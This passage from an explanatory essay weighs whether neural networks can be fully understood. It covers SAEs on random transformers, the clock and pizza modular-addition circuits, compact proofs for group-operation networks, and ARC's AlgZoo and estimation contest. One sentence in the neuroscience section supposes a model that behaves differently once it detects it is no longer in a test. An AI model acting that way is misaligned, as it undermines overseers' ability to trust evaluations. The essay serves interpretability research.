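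The random networks had learned nothing, but they still carried information about their input. The word "small" enters a random network as the same list of numbers each time, and the random weights transform that list consistently. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "small", and Heap and colleagues show one that did. A description that mentions size will then score well. The noise control destroys this consistency, which would explain its low scores.

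To look for a difference that the scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each item's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token i. An item that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low. Only the trained models had items that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

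The first version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. In the retitled later version, Heap and colleagues fault the scores and say the result does not imply that SAEs miss learned features. The later claim fits the entropy results better.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B with some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values, leaving the language model unchanged. In one version, the dictionary's directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Its results were close to those of normal SAEs. It scored 0.79 for explained variance, against 0.85 for normal SAEs, and 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90. On a test of whether researchers could change one fact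 in the model without disturbing others, it did as well as normal SAEs or slightly better.

These "near-random" directions can still learn a good deal. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the fact-editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6, so those measures do respond to learning. But the normal SAE was no more accurate than the one with fixed random directions at detecting a concept such as sentiment from a single dictionary item (both scored 0.70 in one comparison). With 73,728 items to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

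### When a failure or a success counts

These tests suggest a criterion. A method's failure counts against feasibility only if the method succeeds on comparable systems where success is known to be possible. Its success counts only if it reports nothing where there is nothing to find. Both parts follow from Bayes' rule. Let s be the chance that the method reports an explanation when a correct one exists, and f the chance that it reports one when none exists. Then

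odds that an explanation exists, after a failure = prior odds × (1 − s)/(1 − f)

odds that an explanation exists, after a success = prior odds × s/f

The table gives the resulting probabilities for someone who starts at 50%. The values of s and f are illustrative.

| Method | s | f | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| Misses most explanations | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47% | 67% |
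| Finds explanations nearly everywhere | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% | 53% |

The analyses of the 6502 microprocessor recovered almost none of the chip's known organisation, so a similar failure on a brain would be almost no evidence about whether the brain has such an organisation. Finding a meaningful pattern in the sentences that most activate a BERT neuron is also weak evidence that the neuron represents it, because the top sentences for random directions looked just as meaningful.

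Researchers can estimate s only on systems that someone already understands, which are probably easier to interpret than average. A method that finds every circuit in Tracr's networks may find few in a large language model, even if the circuits exist. So failing an easy test is good evidence that a method is weak, but passing one doesn't make the method's later failures strong evidence that a network has no explanation. For that, the test systems would have to resemble the target in size, training and how much each layer represents, and no such systems exist for the largest language models.

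The value of f is also hard to estimate, as the disputes over saliency maps and SAEs show. To call a result a false alarm, researchers need to know the correct answer for the random network, which depends on the claim being tested. A direction in a random transformer can respond to the word "small", so reporting that it does is not a false alarm, but reporting that the model learned the direction in training is.

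### Neuroscience as a comparison

Neuroscience is the obvious precedent for trying to explain a large network that nobody designed, and its record is not encouraging. Brown wrote in 2014 that the field kept discovering effects but had no comparably strong standard model of how they arise from mechanisms. If interpretability resembles neuroscience, it will probably take a long time. The resemblance is weaker evidence that interpretability is impossible, since nobody has shown that the brain can't be understood either.

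*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay from 2022, draws a stronger conclusion. It compares large AI systems to ecosystems and brains, which it describes as computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can predict what they will do, so one has to run them to find out. Its main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate a brain from the bottom up, whose failure it attributes to irreducibility. But the critic it quotes, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, objected to the project's timing, calling its goal "radically premature". The essay also concedes that detailed causal understanding of an AI system may be achievable with enough time and computing power.

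Irreducibility would not rule out understanding. Running the program may be the quickest way to find out what a 6502 will draw on the screen, but engineers understand the chip completely. A reader commented on the essay that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it, but that someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. A safety team might need only a rough prediction, such as whether a model will behave differently when it detects that it is no longer in a test.

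The main reason to expect interpretability to progress faster than neuroscience is better access to the system being studied, as Potts and Goodfire argue. Neuroscientists record from a small part of a brain that changes while they study it, and they can't repeat an experiment from the same starting state. Interpretability researchers can run the same input a thousand times with one activation changed. The forum essay replies that better access will speed up the work only moderately. The 6502 study gives that reply some support. Jonas and Kording had complete access to a deterministic system with only a few thousand parts and could repeat any intervention, but their analyses still failed, which suggests that missing data isn't the only obstacle in neuroscience.

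But Jonas and Kording did not use everything their access to the chip allowed. They studied it running three games and had no way to choose its instructions. Interpretability researchers can write two prompts that differ in one name and trace which activations differ as a result. They can also compile a network with a known circuit and measure how often their methods miss it. Neuroscientists can't build a brain with a known circuit, so they can't judge in the same way how serious a method's failure is.

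## Modular addition: a small network that researchers did reverse-engineer

In the field's best-known success, researchers recovered an algorithm that a network had learned in training, not one they had built into it as with Tracr. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and worked out how it does so. Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has roughly 227,000 weights. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

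### Addition on a circle

The network turns addition into rotation. Its embedding places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. The network represents a by the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

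sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of a + b. Going past the top of the circle takes care of the remainder, as it does on a clock. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A clock face is a small example, with 12 numbers spaced 30 degrees apart. Adding 11 and 4 starts with their coordinates, (0.87, −0.5) for 330 degrees and (−0.5, 0.87) for 120 degrees. The first identity gives 0.87 × (−0.5) − (−0.5) × 0.87 = 0, and the second gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1, after rounding. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, the position of 3. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

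With 113 numbers, one circle doesn't separate the answers well enough. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network adds the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the one that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

The identities require multiplication, which is awkward for neurons that only add up their inputs and apply ReLU. Some of the multiplication happens in the attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. A head multiplies the information at each position by a weight that depends on the input, so it can multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Two of the network's four heads do this. A layer of 512 ReLU neurons then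 produces the coordinates of a + b.

### The evidence for the account

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the circles in the weights using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, and the later layers used 5 of those. When they measured the neuron layer's output along the directions that feed the final scores, the predicted sine or cosine of w(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of its variance.

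Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula at a single frequency, as the account predicts. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the network's loss by only 3%. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores. When the researchers removed the ten directions that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

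The account also explained a delay in the network's learning. The network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data, but it only began to answer new ones correctly after roughly 10,000. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with the five frequencies removed and with only those frequencies kept. They found that the network gradually came to rely on the circles between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its ordinary training and test losses stayed almost flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed what remained of the memorised solution.

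This is strong evidence that the network adds by rotation. But replacing the scores with the five cosines reduced the loss by about 80%, whereas an exact description would have left it unchanged. The account therefore leaves out something that makes the network slightly worse. It also describes the neuron layer's inputs and outputs without explaining how the ReLU neurons turn one into the other. The paper's claim to "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" is fair only if "the algorithm" means the method of addition rather than everything the network computes.

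### Clocks and pizzas

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same algorithm with different frequencies. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a similar network can use a different algorithm. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. With ordinary attention, the network learned the method above, which they call the clock. In another version, they fixed the attention weights, so the heads could no longer multiply. That network also placed the numbers on circles and answered every question correctly, but it used a method they call the pizza.

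The pizza method averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On the clock face, the midpoint between 11 and 4 is (0.18, 0.18), at an angle of 45 degrees. That is half of 90 degrees, the angle of the right answer, so the network has to double it. Doubling requires only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily. The score for an answer c is then

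|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is only 0.26 for 11 and 4, and zero for opposite numbers such as 10 and 4, where the method cannot distinguish the answers. Using several circles helps because numbers opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

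When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula 75%. Finding circles in an embedding is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm. By their strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later study.

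*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. Similarly, in a network that adds modulo 59, a group of neurons with frequency 15 narrows the answer to numbers about four apart, and other groups narrow it further. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that the Fourier method also appears in a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one at a time and has no attention heads.

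So whether these networks share one algorithm depends on how much detail the explanation has to include. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that many researchers have reverse-engineered particular algorithms for modular addition, but few have systematically compared how different networks represent the numbers.

### Rival accounts of group operations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives the same result as a single operation in the set. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The network looks up the matrices for its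 two inputs, multiplies them and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the scores reduce to the clock formula.

In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss. Stander and colleagues described the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) as working by elimination. In their account, a neuron might cover the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to the third place. It stays near zero if the correct answer is one of the 24, and otherwise lowers their scores relative to those of the other rearrangements.

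Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the network, and the results were consistent with it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network that the account could not describe, and the results were again consistent with the account. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have shown it to be wrong.

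### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that would be harder for a wrong or vague explanation to pass, so they used one from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. An explanation is better if it gives a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

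In Wu and colleagues' version, a program uses the explanation to build an idealised network. For each input, it calculates the right answer's lead over the closest wrong answer in the idealised network. It also calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 5 and the differences could reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the program counts the input as a failure, even though the real network may well be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, because the program checks the explanation against the actual weights.

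Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers much more attention and copy the number that gets the most. The table gives averages for three of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
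| Use the network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the detailed explanation of the paths | 2 million | 70.2% |

The explanation made the proofs far shorter, but the shortest ones guaranteed much less. The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small leftovers in the weights that the explanation treats as unimportant. Their combined effect in the real network is small, but without an explanation of why, a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination.

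Wu and colleagues applied the test to 100 networks trained on S5. The proof based on elimination could guarantee only 0% accuracy for each one. They did not build a separate proof from Chughtai and colleagues' account, which does not explain how the neurons multiply matrices. Their own account combines the two and adds a missing part. In it, the network learns a small set of points that each operation only rearranges, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and uses a neuron for each ordered pair of points.

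This explained why networks learn one of S5's four-dimensional representations much more often than another of the same size, a question the earlier work had left open. The first needs a set of 5 points and so at least 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

The proof based on this account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and it ran about three times as fast as checking every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. These failures exposed real gaps in Wu and colleagues' understanding. When they inspected the networks, they found that many departed from the account in specific ways, such as lacking neurons for some of the pairs.

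But a guarantee of 0% does not show that an explanation is false. All the networks had the patterns that Chughtai and Stander reported, and Wu and colleagues concede that their proof for the elimination account may have been too pessimistic. In the terms used for known-answer tests, f is low and s may be low too, so a pass is strong evidence for an explanation, but a failure is only weak evidence against it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging explanations found in other ways, because it measures both accuracy and simplicity.

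### The layer that the first account left out

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the neuron layer works in pizza networks. Until then, researchers' only confirmation that the layer doubles the angle had come from running every input and looking at the output.

Each neuron in the layer has a preferred angle. It responds most strongly when the midpoint of the two inputs lies in that direction, and it raises the scores of answers at twice the angle. The preferred angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons' contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. With infinitely many neurons, and leaving out the midpoint's distance from the centre, the sum would become an integral over all angles φ from −π to π:

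∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the clock score multiplied by a constant. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the actual sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5% on average. A short proof from the weights could only guarantee an upper bound on the error of between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency. These bounds are loose, but they still rule out an error as large as the result.

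Yip and colleagues also found that the pizza label was incomplete. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in this network's scores, and the pizza formula only 86%, because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This response adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)), which helps most where the pizza method is weakest. For 11 and 4 on the clock face, the pizza factor is 0.26 and the extra factor is 0.87. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra component but thought it did not significantly affect the final predictions.

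These results cover networks with fixed attention. They do not explain the neuron layer in the network that Nanda and colleagues originally studied, in which the attention heads also perform multiplication.

### What the success is evidence of

Networks trained on modular addition and related tasks refute the claim that no trained network can be understood. The 45 networks trained on S5 are particularly good examples, because the guarantees cover every possible input and depend on an explanation that people can follow. However, the proof shows only that the right answer gets the highest score on nearly all inputs, and does not explain the exact scores.

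The modular addition result is much weaker evidence about large language models. Researchers chose the task because they already knew its mathematics, and they could list every input along with its correct answer. Nanda and colleagues point out that their network solves the task with a single circuit and that the analysis still took a lot of manual effort. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact circuit analysis is difficult for some other modular operations because they have no known formula like the one for addition. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still described a full understanding of modular addition in transformers as challenging, especially in theory. Small size alone does not make a network easy to explain, since AlgZoo includes a 432-parameter network that researchers have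 not fully explained.

Suppose the probability that large models can be fully understood starts at 50%, and the chance of explaining the modular addition network was 90% if they can be and 80% if they can't. The success would then raise that probability to only about 53%. Someone who thought training always produces incomprehensible networks should change their mind much more, because that view made this success very unlikely.

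The later revisions are a reason for caution about other successes. Nanda and colleagues' account was consistent with every intervention they tried, but it did not explain how a whole layer worked. Similar omissions would be harder to notice in a large model, where nobody can check every input or write down the correct answer. However, the revisions mostly added to the earlier findings and did not overturn them. Incompleteness would be a better reason to give up if further work had stopped filling the gaps. Researchers filled several within two years, though many of the S5 networks and the networks without circles remained unexplained.

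Structureless noise may be a harder gap to close. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from one layer to the next. If they are right, some networks have no proof that is both short and tight, even if people understand everything those networks have learned to do. Full understanding of those networks would then be impossible in principle, but only by a standard that requires such a proof. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement and estimating how the errors typically combine, rather than bounding the worst case.

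## AlgZoo: a 432-parameter network that resists full explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to judge AI systems from their weights, supported the work on compact proofs. But it argued in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that structureless noise makes proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC prefers to estimate the noise's combined effect, assuming that the noise has no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. People reason like this when they guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. For the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

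In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of small trained networks that are hard to explain even when no proof is required. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they "more-or-less fully understand" has 32. The researchers put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters and could not fully explain it. They think ambitious researchers have spent too little time trying to fully understand slightly complex networks, compared with the time spent partly understanding enormous ones.

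### Explanations as estimates

For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the network's performance deduced from its structure. For example, a ReLU neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and receive two independent inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum of the inputs then has variance 2² + (−1)² = 5, so the neuron's average activation is √(5/(2π)), or about 0.89. This calculation uses the neuron's weights, whereas sampling would estimate the average by running the neuron on thousands of random inputs.

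ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how strict the word "deduced" is. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method may count only the hundred inputs it has checked, because nothing in the known structure implies that the others behave the same way. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation for this, and the method needs that explanation before it can give the right answer.

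The practical motive for a full explanation is to estimate the probability of rare failures. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all.

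One of the two ways ARC judges an estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the result divided by the number of runs. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, the variance is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. Each run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications. To match sampling, a mechanistic method would have to be as accurate with about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

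The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that some mechanistic method can always compete in this way if it has a suitable explanation of the network. In the time that N runs would take, up to a constant factor, the method should achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance / N

The explanation can be at most a fixed multiple of the network's length. Because such an explanation could still just contain the answer, ARC also requires the method to do well on average over many related questions, such as how accurate the network is when the first number is 0.7. A stricter version of the principle adds that finding the explanation should take no more computation than training the network, up to a constant factor.

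The principle does not require people to be able to follow the explanation. ARC expects the structures in neural networks to be far too complex for full human understanding, and wants an algorithm to use the explanation. ARC therefore already considers full understanding infeasible for human minds under Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition, which requires a translation that humans can understand. It thinks full understanding may be possible under a definition based on predicting behaviour.

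### Surprise accounting

The other way to judge an estimate is surprise accounting, which gives a threshold for full understanding. It measures surprise in bits. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of 1 in 2,048 carries 11 bits because 2,048 = 2¹¹.

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, or 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, takes one bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits of surprise, for a total of 107 bits.

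A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. Confirming this means checking the last gate, 15 places where a NOT gate could be, and 7 pairs of AND and OR gates. These checks take 23 bits in total and leave no remaining surprise. There is nothing further to find, because the circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then negated it.

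For a trained network, ARC compares the total surprise with the bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, uses 10 bits. ARC considers the network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the optimisation. If an explanation relies on more coincidences than training could have produced, it is probably missing the reason for some of them.

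### The ten-parameter network

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest of these handles two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is a recurrent network with a state h, a pair of neuron activations that start at zero and change each time it reads a number:

new h = ReLU(Wh + vx)

Here x is the number the network has just read. W contains four weights and v contains two. After the last number, four more weights turn h into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the higher score.

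ARC wrote a version by hand that always gets the answer right, in which v is (1, −1) and W has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If the numbers are 3 and then 1, h becomes (3, 0) and then (0, 2). In general, the first neuron ends up with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the second neuron ends up with the amount by which the first exceeds the second. The final weights give position 1 the first activation minus the second, which is −2 here, and position 2 the opposite, which is 2, so the network correctly picks position 2.

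The trained network is similar, but its weights are less tidy and it makes about one mistake in 13,000. To explain this rate, ARC studied D, the score for position 2 minus the score for position 1. It should be positive when the first number, x₁, is larger than the second, x₂. As long as no neuron switches on or off, D changes in a straight line, so it has the form

D = ax₁ − bx₂

with a and b both positive. If every pair of numbers is a point on a plane, the points fall into six wedges that meet at the origin, each with its own a and b.

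Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x₁ = x₂, so knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to determine the sign of D. In one of these wedges, x₁ is positive and larger than x₂, and a is larger than b. Then ax₁ is larger than bx₂, so D is positive, as it should be.

The line x₁ = x₂ runs through the other two wedges, where a and b have to be almost equal. They differ by about one part in 2,048. If b is the larger, the network gets the answer wrong when both numbers are positive and x₁ is larger than x₂ by less than that fraction. These pairs form a sliver with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. The two wedges together contain 1/2,048 of a radian of such slivers, out of 2π radians in the full circle. Random pairs from a bell curve are equally likely to lie in every direction, so the error rate is about

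1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. ARC counts the surprise as follows.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons without changing what the network computes | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 in W is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
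| Deduce the form of D in each wedge | 0 |
| Check which of a and b is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| Check that a and b agree to one part in 2,048 in two wedges | 22 |
| Surprise that remains given the explanation | about 0 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC considers this full understanding because 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation in training, which probably had to make a and b nearly equal. ARC judged this match rather than measuring it. The 4 bits also arguably repeat facts already counted, because in each of the four wedges the ratio of a to b equals the size of one of the weights in W, which ARC had already compared with 1. A few bits hardly matter here, but a threshold that depends on choices about what to count would be harder to apply to a close case.

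### Why the method stops working

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC would not count checking every region as full understanding, because each check adds surprise. Its researchers instead used approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduce both the surprise and the computation. They produced two accuracy estimates, one using more symmetries than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure than before that they fully understand the network, but they learned enough to hand-build an improved version that is right 99.99% of the time.

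The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, so a run involves 4 on-or-off states in the smallest network, 12 in the next and 160 in this one. These 160 states can combine in about 10⁴⁸ patterns. Only a small fraction of the patterns can occur, but the number of input regions they define still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A region-by-region explanation would therefore contain far more surprise than the optimisation could account for, since the optimisation can't exceed the information in the weights, which is about 14,000 bits if each weight takes 32 bits.

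Since brute force was infeasible, ARC looked for features, as interpretability researchers usually do. It worked out approximately what five of the 16 neurons compute. The table shows the values these neurons should have after the network has processed 1, 4 and 2.

| Neuron | Approximate activation | After 1, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 4 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds that | 0 |
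| 7 | How far the latest number is below the largest so far | 2 |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, ignoring the number just before the latest | 0 |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, ignoring the number two before the latest | 2 |

In each case, the maximum counts as zero if all the numbers are negative. Neurons 6 and 1 show how the network might find the second-largest number. Leaving out the 4 lowers the maximum to 2, the second-largest number, but leaving out the 1 makes no difference. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and this network is right 99% of the time.

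But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons, so the trained one, with 16, must do at least part of the job differently. Most of its other 11 neurons have many strong connections and no simple description. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design. The descriptions in the table are also only approximate, and the approximation error matters more for the more complex neurons. This error can't be ignored, because an estimate has to account for the network being wrong 4.7% of the time, which is more often than someone who knew only the general idea would expect.

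ARC expects progress to require combining features with the symmetry methods that worked on the smaller networks, and relying mostly on an algorithm to do the work. It would consider even an estimate that matched sampling on this network "a major research breakthrough". Fully understanding the network, as judged by surprise accounting, would be harder still.

### Attempts to meet the challenge

ARC invited others to find such an estimate. Because a method could get close to 95.3% by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over all the altered networks. It also supplies five more networks with the same architecture, and a good method should work equally well on them.

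Two readers gave partial accounts. One found that a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and how long ago the largest appeared, fits the activations of four neurons well. The other set all but the two largest numbers in each sequence to zero, and the network then got every answer right. In that simplified setting, the network's state moves along a spiral as it reads the sequence, and the final weights convert the state's location on the spiral into a position in the sequence. A smaller correction depends on which of the two numbers came first.

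ARC asked in reply whether the second reader could use this account to estimate the network's accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights, not just observing them. The reader then worked out which neurons are on at each step after a large number arrives. Once those are known, the rest of the calculation is linear and has only two or three important dimensions. This is progress on the mechanism, but if the network is always right without the eight smaller numbers, then those numbers cause its mistakes, and the error rate can't be predicted from an account that leaves them out.

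No one appears to have met the challenge by early October 2026, and ARC has not announced a solution.

### A contest on random networks

ARC has meanwhile made progress on untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that estimates the average output of an MLP (a plain layered network) with random weights, without running the network. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, variances and more complicated correlations layer by layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the operations. It often took longer to run, because ARC had not optimised the code.

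The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues, conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, not just sampling, if it has a record of how training selected the weights. The paper's method is far from showing this, because it tracks only the simplest correlations and training can make particular complicated ones important. ARC hopes to handle trained networks by starting from random weights and updating the explanation after every training step, but expects this to be much harder.

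ARC then organised a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The contest also uses random networks, so nobody can win by explaining an AlgZoo network. ARC said it chose random networks because good estimates for trained networks are hard "even for tiny models". Entrants submit a program that reads a network's weights and predicts the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. The program may use sampling, but AIcrowd limits how much computation it can use. A grader compares the predictions with averages from a very large number of runs.

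The first phase opened in June with $50,000 in prizes and networks 32 layers deep. Each program could use roughly as much computation as 65,000 runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best methods so far had mostly been variations on sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and only 16 layers deep to give ARC's kind of method a better chance. When the second phase was announced, the final check of the first-phase entries on unseen networks was still under way. The second phase closes on 17 October 2026.

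One participant, jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd out of 311, describes a test in which another team replaced every approximation in the standard method of calculating correlations with the true value. This version would have finished only about fifth, so if the test was sound, better approximations would not have been enough to win. But the published methods may not be typical. *A technique census of Phase 1* notes that one entrant checked 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had scored better than their own, nearly all without a public explanation.

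The first-phase result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that a good enough method exists. But it is a setback, since random networks were supposed to be the easy case. If a cleverer sampling method won, that would not bring ARC much closer to its goal. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* prioritize mechanistic methods and give less weight to methods that rely heavily on sampling.

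### How much a tiny network can show about a large one

The AlgZoo failure might seem to justify a simple criterion for giving up, namely that researchers who can't fully explain 432 parameters have no hope of explaining billions. The main argument for this comes from ARC, which calls full understanding of these networks "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks. AlgZoo also avoids a weakness of the modular addition result, where researchers already knew a formula that the network might be using. AlgZoo's tasks are just as simple to state, but no textbook contains the trained network's solution.

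If ARC is right about the prerequisite, a long run of failures would be more informative than a success. The table gives illustrative numbers for someone who starts at 50% on whether large models can be fully understood. Under its assumptions, sustained work would almost certainly explain the 432-parameter network if large models can be fully understood, and might well explain it even if they can't.

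| Effort on the 432-parameter network | Chance of success if large models can be understood | Chance if they can't | Probability they can, after failure | Probability they can, after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So far | 30% | 20% | 47% | 60% |
| Ten years of work by many teams | 95% | 60% | 11% | 61% |

The present situation is closer to the first row. ARC credits several researchers, visitors and collaborators, and a few readers have tried in their spare time. That is very little effort, so the failure to fully explain the network should barely change anyone's mind about whether mechanistic interpretability is feasible.

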